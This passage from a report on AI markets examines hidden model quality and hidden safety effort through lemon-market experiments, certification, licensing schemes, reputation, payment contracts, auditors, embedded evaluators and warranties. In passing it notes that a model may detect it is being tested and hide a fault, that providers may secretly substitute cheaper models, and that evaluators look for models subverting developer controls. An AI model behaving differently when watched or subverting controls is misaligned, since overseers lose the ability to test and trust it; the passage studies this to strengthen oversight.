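*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau et al., 2026) reviews evidence from other markets and finds it mixed but mostly favourable to mandatory disclosure. Prominent hygiene grades led restaurants to improve their practices and drew customers to the cleaner ones. When nutrition labels were voluntary, makers of healthier food tended to use them and others often did not. Public report cards on healthcare providers influenced patients' choices but also led providers to select patients by risk. An AI developer could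 similarly choose tests that its model is likely to pass.

### What people did with labels in an experimental market

Erlei and colleagues then tested how people choose among AI systems when some are lemons. They recruited 330 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person completed ten rounds of each of three tasks: judging whether a picture of skin showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants earned 30 coins for each correct answer.

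In each round, participants could decide for themselves or delegate the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. (One passage in the paper gives 15% as the lemons' error rate, but the payoffs are based on 15% accuracy.) Participants found out after each round whether the answer was correct. The researchers refreshed the pool every round, so nobody could find a good system and stay with it.

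The pool contained three, six or nine lemons, and the researchers did not tell participants how many. For each number of lemons, 50 people saw only the systems' names and another 50 also saw an accuracy label, which showed roughly 65% or 90%. Every good system had a high label, but so did a third of the lemons. These high-label lemons represented systems that do well in tests but fail elsewhere because their training data is poor. Another 30 people faced nine lemons with full disclosure of accuracy and data quality, which together identified the one good system.

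Erlei and colleagues expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. A person who wants to maximize earnings should therefore always delegate with three lemons, only when there are labels with six, and only under full disclosure with nine. The table shows why and gives the results for the groups that saw no labels or only accuracy labels.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Accuracy of a system picked at random | Accuracy of a system picked at random from those with a high label | Decisions delegated, both groups combined | Extra correct answers per ten rounds with labels |
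|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 80.6% | 60% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45.0% | 65.0% | 48% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 22.5% | 33.8% | 33% | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |

Participants delegated less when there were more lemons, but they still delegated too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and their estimates barely improved with experience.

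Labels helped people choose better systems but did not change how often they delegated. Participants who had labels and faced six lemons did about as well as those who had no labels and faced three. The benefit of labels shrank as lemons became more common, partly because the labels became less informative. The share of high-label systems that were lemons rose from one in eight with three lemons to three in four with nine.

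Full disclosure had the largest effect, adding about three correct answers per ten rounds compared with no information. Yet participants delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, even though they could see which system was right 90% of the time. By deciding the rest themselves, they lost 147 coins on average, or about five correct answers out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI as possible reasons, but the experiment did not test them. This group was small and always faced nine lemons, so seeing so many bad systems may also have discouraged people from using the good one.

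The experiment measured accuracy rather than disposition, which probably made the buyers' task easier. A lemon was wrong 85% of the time, and its user found out at once. If a model behaves dangerously in one conversation in 1,000, most users will never see it happen. People who learned so little from frequent, visible errors would probably learn even less about a disposition that rarely shows.

Erlei and colleagues also held the sellers fixed, in that the simulated systems could not change their price, choose what to disclose or leave the market. So the results show how buyers respond to hidden quality, but not whether good sellers then withdraw, which is the other half of adverse selection. The lemons also could not try to earn better labels, as a real developer might.

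### Certificates that attract the wrong applicants

A certifier can examine evidence that buyers lack the time or skill to check. But a certificate helps buyers only if good products are more likely to have one than bad products. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) found that trustworthy websites were not more likely than untrustworthy ones to display seals of trust.

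Edelman examined about half a million popular websites, using data from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he served. SiteAdvisor's software visited each site, gave it a unique email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed any programs on offer to check them for spyware. Of the 924 sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without one. The difference remained when he controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

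TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own statements, earned its fees from the sites it certified, and had revoked only two certificates in ten years. Untrustworthy sites could therefore get a seal easily, and they needed one more than sites that customers already trusted. The seal also seems to have become less reliable over time. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006, although Edelman had to judge the earlier sites by their later behaviour. He suggests that the first, reputable members gave the seal a good name, which less reputable sites could exploit while users were slow to notice.

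TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding when an earlier version appeared, replying that about 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. Even if both claims were true, certified sites could still be worse than average if enough bad sites applied. TRUSTe's rules and SiteAdvisor's tests also covered different things. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Users probably mistook the seal for a general sign of good conduct.

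A rival certifier, BBBOnLine, examined applicants more thoroughly, and only three of its 287 certified sites were untrustworthy. The sample is too small to show that BBBOnLine's seal was better than no seal. Its checks were slow, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

A certificate for AI models could go wrong in the same way. Suppose half of all models are safe. Only half of the developers with safe models apply for a certificate, because the rest can rely on their reputation, while 90% of those with unsafe models apply. Every safe model passes the test. If the test catches 58% of the unsafe models tested, 57% of certified models are safe, compared with 45% of uncertified ones. If it catches only 22.2%, 42% of certified models are safe, compared with 63% of uncertified ones. With these application rates, a certified model is more likely to be safe than an uncertified one only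 if the test catches more than 44% of the unsafe models tested.

A stricter certifier can raise that figure for faults that show up in tests, but not when a flawed model gives the same answers as a sound one in every test. This can happen if the fault appears only in rare circumstances or the model detects that it is being tested. The certifier can add new tests and keep them secret, or ask to see the training data. It can also make a narrower claim, such as that the model reached a certain score on certain tasks. A narrow claim is more likely to be true, but buyers may take it as a general assurance of safety, as web users apparently did. It also covers only the version tested, so an update can make it out of date.

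### Terms that only a safe provider would accept

TRUSTe's fee did not keep bad sites out, because a site that applied could expect to get the seal. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) shows how a regulator could screen providers by setting terms that make entry unprofitable for those whose models break its rules.

In one licensing scheme, a provider pays an entry fee *C* and chooses a licence from a menu before the regulator tests its model. The licence sets how much the provider may earn for each possible test result, up to a limit *R*. The provider therefore stakes the fee on how well its model will do. The regulator designs the menu so that a provider with a non-compliant model cannot expect to earn more than the fee from any licence, but every provider with a compliant model can expect to earn more than the fee from at least one.

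The simplest licence lets the provider earn the full *R* if its model passes and nothing if it fails. Suppose *R* is 250 and the fee *C* is 15, as in one of Singh and colleagues' experiments. The test must then give a non-compliant model at most a 6% chance of passing, so that its provider expects to earn no more than the 15 it pays to enter. The provider of a compliant model with a 90% chance of passing expects to earn 225 before the fee. If the test passed 42% of non-compliant models, the regulator would have to raise the fee to at least 105.

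Without the stake, providers can abuse even a good test. If a submission costs only 2, a 6% chance of earning 250 makes any bad model worth submitting. Singh and colleagues warn that providers who know a test's error rate may train and submit many bad models, hoping that some will pass.

The provider can also choose how strongly to bet on its model. Suppose the rule requires a model to give safe answers more than 90% of the time. The licence starts at 15, and the regulator multiplies it after each answer by

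1 + *λ*(*h* − 0.9)

Here *h* is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, and the provider chooses *λ*. A provider that sets *λ* at 1 gains 10% after each safe answer and loses 90% after each unsafe one. If its model never gives an unsafe answer, the licence reaches the limit of 250 after 30 answers. If exactly 90% of its answers are safe, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so the provider cannot expect to earn more than its fee. A provider with a less safe model loses money on average at any positive *λ*.

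Singh and colleagues tried a related licence on image models that sort land birds from water birds. In the training pictures, 95% of the water birds appeared against water, so a model could do well by using the background instead of the bird. They trained one model by the ordinary method, which often learned this shortcut, and another by a method that discourages it. The second model's licence grew to the limit of 250, while the first model's never earned back the fee of 15. The two differed mainly on hard pictures, such as water birds on land. But the researchers knew which fault they were looking for and had a model with that fault to compare against, and a regulator looking for an unknown disposition would lack both advantages.

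The scheme also works only for certain rules. Singh and colleagues prove that a menu can keep out every non-compliant provider and attract every compliant one only if any random mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant, and the set of non-compliant test results includes its boundary. Suppose a rule requires more than 85% safe answers on biology and on hacking. Model A scores 100% on biology and 80% on hacking, and model B does the reverse, so both break the rule. But a provider that sends each request to A or B with equal probability would score 90% on both subjects and comply. Under any licence, this provider would expect to earn the average of what A and B would earn. If neither A nor B would earn enough to cover the fee, the mixture wouldn't either, so the regulator must let in a non-compliant model or shut out a compliant provider.

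This matters because regulators often use checklists, and a provider that fails any item is non-compliant. Singh and colleagues suggest either banning the mixtures as well, which excludes some compliant providers, or replacing the checklist with a single average score. An average is easier to enforce, but good results in one area can offset dangerous results in another.

The regulator must therefore base its rule on evidence that its tests can produce. Singh and colleagues define a provider's type as the pattern of evidence its model generates. Two providers whose models behave alike in every test have the same type, even if one model would do harm outside the tests. They would earn the same under every licence, so no fee could separate them.

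The scheme also requires developers to know how their models are likely to perform. An overconfident developer may enter with a bad model and lose its fee. Because developers pay the fee in advance, the scheme does not depend on their ability to pay damages later, which is an advantage when they may lack the assets to do so. An ordinary customer could not limit what a developer earns from everyone else, but a large deployer could offer similar terms by tying its own payments to the results of its own tests.

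### When few buyers understand a truthful certificate

Even a truthful certificate has little effect if most buyers cannot interpret it. Zhang, Li and Bao analyse this problem in a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed. They consider two AI firms that each choose whether to sell a reliable model or an unreliable one. The reliable model is slower, costs more to run and requires upfront investment. Its developer can buy a truthful certificate, but only some buyers understand it. The others choose mainly by price and speed, although they too would benefit from greater reliability.

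In Zhang, Li and Bao's model, suppose each user values reliability at 20 but loses 2 from the slower service, and the reliable model costs the firm 3 more per user to run. Users are moderately attached to their current provider (*t* = 10), and half of them understand the certificate, which is free. A firm will then build a reliable model only if the investment is less than about 1.8 per user in the market, but society is better off with one reliable provider as long as the investment is less than about 8.7. Between those figures, both firms sell unreliable models, an outcome the researchers call a quality trap.

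The table shows how certification, liability and minimum standards affect a market in this trap differently, using the example with an investment of 4 per user.

| Policy | What the firms build |
|---|---|
| None, and half of users understand the certificate | Two unreliable models |
| Clearer certificates that all users understand | One reliable model and one unreliable |
| Liability that adds 3 per user to the cost of an unreliable model | Two unreliable models |
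| Liability that adds 8 per user to the cost of an unreliable model | One reliable model and one unreliable |
| A minimum standard that bans unreliable models | Two reliable models |

Certification works by increasing what buyers will pay, so it depends on their understanding. Liability changes firms' costs and can work even if buyers understand nothing, but a small amount of liability has no effect in this example. A minimum standard directly removes models that fall below it, including cheap, fast ones that may be good enough for low-stakes uses such as brainstorming. Zhang, Li and Bao conclude that the three are not interchangeable and suggest combining them, for example by reducing liability for firms that obtain a certificate.

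The model assumes that certificates are always truthful, so it leaves out the failure that Edelman found. It also assumes that users who understand a certificate act on it fully, but participants in the study by Erlei and colleagues often ignored a system they knew was better than they were. Clearer certificates may therefore achieve less in practice than the table shows.

Zhang, Li and Bao point out that firms in their model choose quality, rather than having it already fixed as a hidden type. Liability and minimum standards work in the example because firms can still decide to build the reliable model. If a developer has already finished a model and does not know it is faulty, liability gives the developer no specific reason to withdraw it, and a minimum standard can exclude it only if a test reveals the fault.

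## What keeps a developer doing safety work that buyers cannot see?

A developer decides how much safety work to put into its next model. Buyers cannot see that work, so it will continue only if the developer expects to lose something by skipping it. Buyers can threaten to switch to another developer, pay according to how the model performs, or rely on an auditor who examines the work itself.

### The value of customers who come back

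In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when the fear of losing customers is enough to keep a seller honest. In their model, no court enforces the seller's promises. Buyers cannot judge quality before they purchase, but they discover it in use and tell all other buyers at no cost. A firm that sells something worse than it promised therefore loses every customer who would pay extra for quality.

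Even with this perfect word of mouth, firms keep their promises only if the price is far enough above the cost of making a good product. If competition pushes the price down to that cost, a firm earns no profit from honest sales and loses nothing when customers leave. It will then cheat, and buyers who expect this will pay only for the lowest quality.

The required margin is easy to derive if the firm sells the same amount each year. Let *m* be an honest firm's yearly profit above the full cost of a good product, *s* the amount it saves by skimping once, and *r* the yearly interest rate. Honesty brings in *m* every year, which is worth *m*/*r* today. Cheating brings in *m* + *s* at the end of the first year and nothing afterwards. Honesty pays if:

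*m*/*r* > (*m* + *s*)/(1 + *r*), which simplifies to *m*/*r* > *s*

A firm stays honest only if the future margins it would lose by cheating are worth more than the one-time saving. Klein and Leffler's model also lets a cheating firm sell more units until buyers discover the deception. At an interest rate of 5%, a high enough price will still keep firms honest unless cheating lets them expand output more than twentyfold.

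In the earlier example of hidden effort, safety work costs 30 and raises the expected value of a model from 44 to 84. Suppose customers buy a new version every year, the interest rate is 10%, and other developers sell careless models at cost. The careful developer needs a margin of more than 3 a year, so it must charge over 33 more than the careless ones. Buyers will pay up to 40 more. Any premium between 33 and 40 keeps the developer careful and leaves its customers better off. At a premium of 31, the developer would still cover the cost of the work, but it would earn more by skipping it.

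The example treats safety work as a cost per customer. In training, the cost is mostly fixed, so a developer saves the same amount by skimping however many customers it has, but puts more profit at risk as sales grow. With ten times as many customers, it needs only a tenth of the margin on each for skimping to be unprofitable. Reputation should therefore restrain an established developer more than a newcomer.

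### When skimping seldom comes to light

In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers always find out when a seller skimps. If they find out with only a probability *q* each year, a developer that skimps risks only that share of its future margins, and the condition for doing the work becomes *m* > *rs*/*q*. In the example, buyers pay at most 40 extra and the work costs 30, so the margin cannot exceed 10.

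| Chance that buyers discover the skimping each year | Yearly margin needed to prevent it | Will buyers pay enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | Yes |
| 50% | 6 | Yes |
| 30% | 10 | Only just |
| 10% | 30 | No |
| 1% | 300 | No |

Impatience has a similar effect. A developer that badly needs to overtake a rival this year may care much less about later profits. If it discounts them at 50% a year, it needs a margin of 15 even when discovery is certain.

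Buyers may also see a failure without learning what caused it. In the example, a careful developer's model is still unsafe 20% of the time, compared with 70% for a careless one. Suppose every unsafe model is exposed and customers leave for good after any failure. A careful developer then expects to lose its customers eventually through bad luck, so its reputation is worth *m*/(0.1 + 0.2) instead of *m*/0.1. Skimping raises the yearly chance of losing that reputation by 0.5. The developer does the work only if 0.5 × *m*/0.3 is more than 30, which requires a margin above 18. No price that buyers would accept gives the developer that margin. Buyers could sustain the safety work only by forgiving the failures of careful developers, and they would need evidence about the work to do so.

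Reputation is an even weaker incentive when nobody can trace a failure to the developer. Klein and Leffler note that if buyers cannot identify the firm behind a bad product, the whole industry loses sales. A traveller misled by an agency's chatbot, for example, may not know which developer's model it uses. If five developers of equal size share the blame, the one that skimped on safety loses only a fifth of the sales it would lose if buyers could identify it, so the margin needed to keep it from skimping rises from 3 to 15. Third parties have no purchases to withdraw, so harm to them affects the developer's reputation only if its customers care.

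### Paying for results

A provider can also skimp after the sale. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) studies a provider that offers its best model but secretly answers some requests with a cheaper one. Customers usually pay a fixed price per token, so each substitution adds to the provider's profit. A hospital that orders summaries of medical notes may attribute a poor summary to chance, because even the best model sometimes writes one. The paper treats such substitution as moral hazard and proposes that customers pay according to an automated score of each answer.

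In the simplest case, an answer either passes or fails. Let *b* be the extra cost of using the better model. A payment *t* for each pass removes the temptation if:

*t* × (better model's pass rate − cheaper model's pass rate) ≥ *b*

Suppose the better model answers 80% of questions correctly, the cheaper one answers 76% correctly, and the better model costs the provider 1 cent more per answer. To make the better model worth using, the customer must pay 1/0.04 = 25 cents for each correct answer. The provider then earns an average of 20 cents per answer with the better model and 19 cents with the cheaper one, so the extra revenue just covers the extra cost. The customer spends an average of 20 cents per answer to keep the provider from saving 1 cent. If the cheaper model were right only 40% of the time, 2.5 cents per correct answer would be enough.

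Saig and colleagues prove a general version for any number of models and scores. The smallest maximum payment that works is *b*/(1 − *R*), where *R* is the sum of the two error rates of the best statistical test for telling the better model from the alternatives. The customer needs to know only an upper limit on *b*, not the provider's costs.

They calculated such contracts for three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and Code Llama models, using published test results. When the provider's exact costs were unknown, the required payment rose by about 15% on each of two sets of programming problems. The easier set required higher payments because the models' scores on it were closer together. For conversations that GPT-4 scored from 1 to 10, the contract with the lowest maximum payment paid nothing for the worst answers, a basic rate for those in the middle and a bonus for the best.

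A customer can reduce the cost by scoring many answers together. Suppose it pays 1,300 cents for a batch of 650 answers, but only if at least 520 are correct. The better model has about an even chance of passing and the cheaper one about a 1% chance. Switching to the cheaper model would save the provider 650 cents but cost it about 660 in expected payments. The customer pays an average of just over 1 cent per answer instead of 20. But the provider receives either 1,300 cents or nothing, so if it dislikes risk, it will want compensation for the gamble, as in Holmstrom's model of hidden effort.

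Scoring every answer prevents the provider from reserving its better model for the questions that count, which is a risk with occasional tests. But rare dangers are much harder to deal with this way. If the better model gives a dangerous answer in one of every 1,000 conversations and the cheaper model does so in two of every 1,000, their pass rates differ by only 0.001. The customer would have to pay 1,000 cents for each safe conversation to stop the provider from switching to the cheaper model to save 1 cent per conversation. Paying by batch would reduce this figure, but each batch would need to contain thousands of conversations, and the automated evaluator would have to recognise the dangerous answers.

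### Work that nobody scores

Paying for measured results can also draw effort away from work that nobody measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) analysed this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. In their best-known example, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the pupils for the test. If the neglected task is important enough, a fixed wage can be better, even when some of the results are easy to measure.

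The effect depends on whether more work on one task makes work on the other more costly. Suppose a developer does *x* units of work on behaviour that tests measure and *y* units on behaviour that they miss, at a total cost of ½*x*² + ½*y*² + *kxy*. The developer gains 6 from each unit of either kind, perhaps because its staff care about safety. Buyers then add a reward of 3 for each unit of measured work. The table shows the work that maximises the developer's gain after costs.

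| How the two kinds of work interact | Work without the reward (measured, unmeasured) | Work with the reward (measured, unmeasured) |
|---|---|---|
| They compete for the same people (*k* = 0.5) | 4, 4 | 8, 2 |
| They do not affect each other (*k* = 0) | 6, 6 | 9, 6 |
| Each makes the other easier (*k* = −0.5) | 12, 12 | 16, 14 |

In the top row, total safety work rises from 8 to 10, but unmeasured work falls by half. If serious accidents come from situations that tests miss, the reward has made the model more dangerous while improving its scores. In the bottom row, the same reward increases both measured and unmeasured work.

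Work on tested safety probably helps untested safety in some cases and takes effort away from it in others. A better method of reading a model's internal activity could help with both tested and untested behaviour. But engineers who spend a month improving the score on a particular test cannot spend that month securing the computers on which tests run. OpenAI's top grade for risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's index gave the company no reason to improve its containment, though one case is not enough to show that testing drew effort away from containment.

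### Auditors who depend on the firms they audit

An audit can cover work that doesn't affect test scores, provided the auditor tells the truth. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a way to make auditors more truthful in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there with high pollution potential had to submit yearly emissions audits to the state regulator, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. A proper audit of a typical textile factory cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but factories that reported a payment paid about 24,000 on average, and some auditors evidently made up their readings.

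The researchers had independent engineering colleges repeat the auditors' measurements at the same places. For airborne particles, the auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings.

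The experiment covered 473 factories and lasted two years. About half of them, chosen at random, came under a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- The colleges rechecked 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

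Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest auditors. The factories' average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories reduced theirs the most. Some misreporting continued, since 39% of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges'.

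Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes reinforce each other. Without random assignment, an auditor could still win customers through a reputation for leniency, and without rechecks, a factory could secretly pay its assigned auditor. The accuracy bonus seems too small to explain the result alone. An auditor could save an estimated 26,000 rupees by not taking measurements, while the gap between the highest and lowest fee was 17,500 rupees. Auditors probably also feared losing future work, though Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that the bonus helped.

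AI lacks two features of the Gujarat case. The regulator there could punish factories for what the audits revealed, and in the year before the study it had cut off electricity or water at about 10% of them. It was also strongly involved in the study from the start, and 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* lists this involvement among the factors behind the use of the study's findings. No public body currently has both the power and the independent measurements to punish AI developers for poor safety work.

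The colleges could also check an auditor by repeating a standard measurement, usually within a couple of weeks. AI auditors have no standard instrument for judging whether a developer searched hard enough for dangerous behaviour. If a second team finds a fault that the first team missed, the first may have been careless or unlucky. Rechecks would work better for narrower claims, such as that the developer ran a certain test before release or monitored all internal use of a model.

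### Rewarding an auditor who finds nothing

Auditing also involves hidden effort, because the public cannot easily see how thorough an auditor is. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) study how to reward AI auditors. They use evolutionary game theory, in which firms and auditors copy the strategies that earn others the most. They warn that paying auditors a bounty for catching unsafe behaviour can be self-defeating, because AI companies learn to adjust their behaviour to their auditor's effort.

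Suppose a developer works safely under a thorough auditor and skimps on safety under a lax one. A thorough audit costs the auditor 10, and the bounty for finding a problem is 40. The thorough auditor finds no problem because the developer has been careful, so it earns no bounty and loses 10. The lax auditor also finds no problem, but it loses nothing. Auditors therefore become lax, and developers skimp.

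Bova and colleagues recommend that the government pay auditors unless it discovers that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. With a payment of 40, the thorough auditor now keeps 30 after its costs. The lax auditor keeps 40 unless the government discovers what it missed. Being thorough earns more on average if the chance of discovery is more than 25%. At Gujarat's recheck rate of 20%, the payment would have to exceed 50. The government still needs its own way to find what auditors miss, but it can check a sample of audits instead of every developer.

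### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised to do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains what such evaluators could add to tests of a finished model. A model can cause harm inside the company long before its release, as in the Hugging Face incident. Many risks also depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and testing the model alone cannot show how good those procedures are. Apollo Research hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its argument applies well to safety work that buyers cannot see.

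Anthropic had begun to carry out its pledge by 15 October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started to receive employee-level access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question. Other partners have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs approval to publish.

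OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will look for signs that models could subvert their developers' controls, and METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a research organisation, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help monitor training. The stays are short. Transluce's will last six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six people who will stay for four months.

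Apollo Research will have access to OpenAI's training records, rewards, reasoning traces and unfinished models, which outsiders seldom see. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, but not because it is unfavourable. The evaluators may speak only to staff OpenAI approves, though they can suggest others.

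Critics say this is much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages, and says that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. He compares Goodfire's role to contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

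The table compares these arrangements with the two systems in Gujarat.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who controls access and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | The auditor reports to the regulator in a fixed format |
| Gujarat, experiment | The researchers, at random | A central fund | The same, with surprise rechecks |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Non-profits were expected to use their own funds | Anthropic sets the limits and may require redactions, but has no veto |
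| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with more limited rights than METR's |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI | Funding of evaluators was still unsettled in October | OpenAI approves staff contacts and may request redactions |

Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to the old system in Gujarat. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Non-profits that use their own money avoid this conflict, but they still depend on the developer for access, and a developer that dislikes a report can decline to invite them again. None of these arrangements assigns evaluators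 at random.

Apollo Research's right to report what OpenAI refused partly makes up for this dependence. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers can then treat a refusal as a possible sign of bad news, though a weak one if OpenAI sometimes refuses just to protect trade secrets.

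A visit agreed in advance also gives the developer time to prepare. Factories in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day. Records of a training run that ended months ago would be harder to fake, which is a good reason to give evaluators old records as well as interviews.

Employees often know best which work the company left out, so their willingness to talk matters. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, and one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. Even if the company is right, staff who are unsure what they may say will probably tell an evaluator less.

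### Rules about who may audit

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed on 29 September 2026, asks each company to have an internal oversight team and an independent board committee, and to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). According to Kumari, in *US AI accord*, it doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how the auditor should test a company's controls. A developer can therefore choose a lenient auditor and still comply.

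The accord may still have sped up the first audits. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI linked its assessments to its commitments under the accord. The assessments also came just after California sued the company, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control.

Evaluators and researchers have proposed stricter terms. METR wants developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access, Reuters reports. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes several levels of assurance, from checks over a limited period to continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Customers could then tell whether an auditor had visited for six weeks or was there permanently.

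Two bills introduced in California in 2025 proposed state oversight of AI auditors. AB 1405 proposed requiring auditors to enrol in a state register, through which people could report misconduct. SB 813 proposed letting the state approve private bodies to certify developers, and giving certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries. Gujarat's old system required auditors to hold a state certificate, which the regulator could withdraw for false reports. Auditors misreported anyway, because the factories chose and paid them and nobody rechecked their readings. If AI developers could choose among several approved bodies, the most lenient would also have an advantage in winning customers, and legal protection would make its certificate more valuable.

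## Can a warranty deal with both problems at once?

A warranty pays out when the product fails, whether the cause was a bad model or too little safety work, so it can address both hidden types and hidden effort. It signals the model's type because the seller of a flawed model expects to pay out more often, and it rewards safety work because each failure prevented saves the developer money. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, argued that warranties serve as signals. Wehrt's survey *Warranties* (1998) credits George Priest with the view of warranties as incentives, which Priest published in 1981.

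### One payment, two effects

Suppose a safe model fails in 2% of contracts and an unsafe one in 20%, and buyers pay 10 more for a model they believe is safe. This example leaves out, for now, what buyers would pay for the compensation itself. A seller who promises a payment *W* for each failure expects to pay 0.02*W* if its model is safe and 0.2*W* if it is unsafe. The seller of a safe model gains from making the promise if *W* is below 500, and the seller of an unsafe model loses by copying it if *W* is above 50. Any payment between 50 and 500 therefore separates the two types.

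The buyer also has to prove that the model failed. If it can prove only one failure in ten, both sellers expect to pay a tenth as much, and the range rises to between 500 and 5,000. A seller that can pay at most 300 then can't use a warranty to prove that its model is safe, because the seller of an unsafe model could make the same promise and gain 10 while expecting to pay only 6.

| Failures the buyer can prove | Payments that separate the types | Can a seller with only 300 separate itself? |
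|---|---|---|
| All | 50 to 500 | Yes |
| Half | 100 to 1,000 | Yes |
| One in ten | 500 to 5,000 | No |

To give the developer the right incentive, the warranty should pay the buyer's actual loss. If buyers are indifferent to risk, a premium of 10 for safety implies that a failure costs them about 56, since 0.18 × 56 is about 10. With a payment of 56, a developer that cuts its failure rate from 20% to 2% saves about 10 per contract, so it will do the work whenever the work costs less than it is worth to the buyer. A payment of 300 would also separate the types, but the developer would then spend up to 54 per contract to prevent an average loss to the buyer of about 10.

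Full compensation also lets buyers ignore failure rates and compare only prices, as Wehrt shows. A competitive seller's price must cover its expected payouts, which are about 1 for the safe model and 11 for the unsafe one. The safe model is therefore cheaper if safety adds less than 10 to the cost of supplying it.

If half of all models are unsafe, a developer that doesn't know whether its own model is safe expects it to fail in 11% of contracts. A warranty that pays 100 on failure would then cost the developer an expected 11 per contract and bring in 10, so the developer would not offer it. With a test that was always right, the developer could offer the warranty only when the model was safe. It would earn 8 per contract half the time, so it would pay up to 4 per contract for the test. A warranty of the right size can therefore give a developer a reason to look for faults, which a duty to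 disclose known faults does not.

Wehrt distinguishes manufacturing flaws, which affect a fraction of the units sold, from design flaws, which affect every unit. A seller who knows of a design flaw will not offer a warranty, and one who is unaware of it may offer one by mistake. Most of the theory therefore deals with manufacturing flaws. A harmful disposition in an AI model is a design flaw, since every customer uses the same model. A warranty on a model is therefore better evidence of what its developer believes than of what the model will do.

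### Do buyers and sellers treat warranties as signals?

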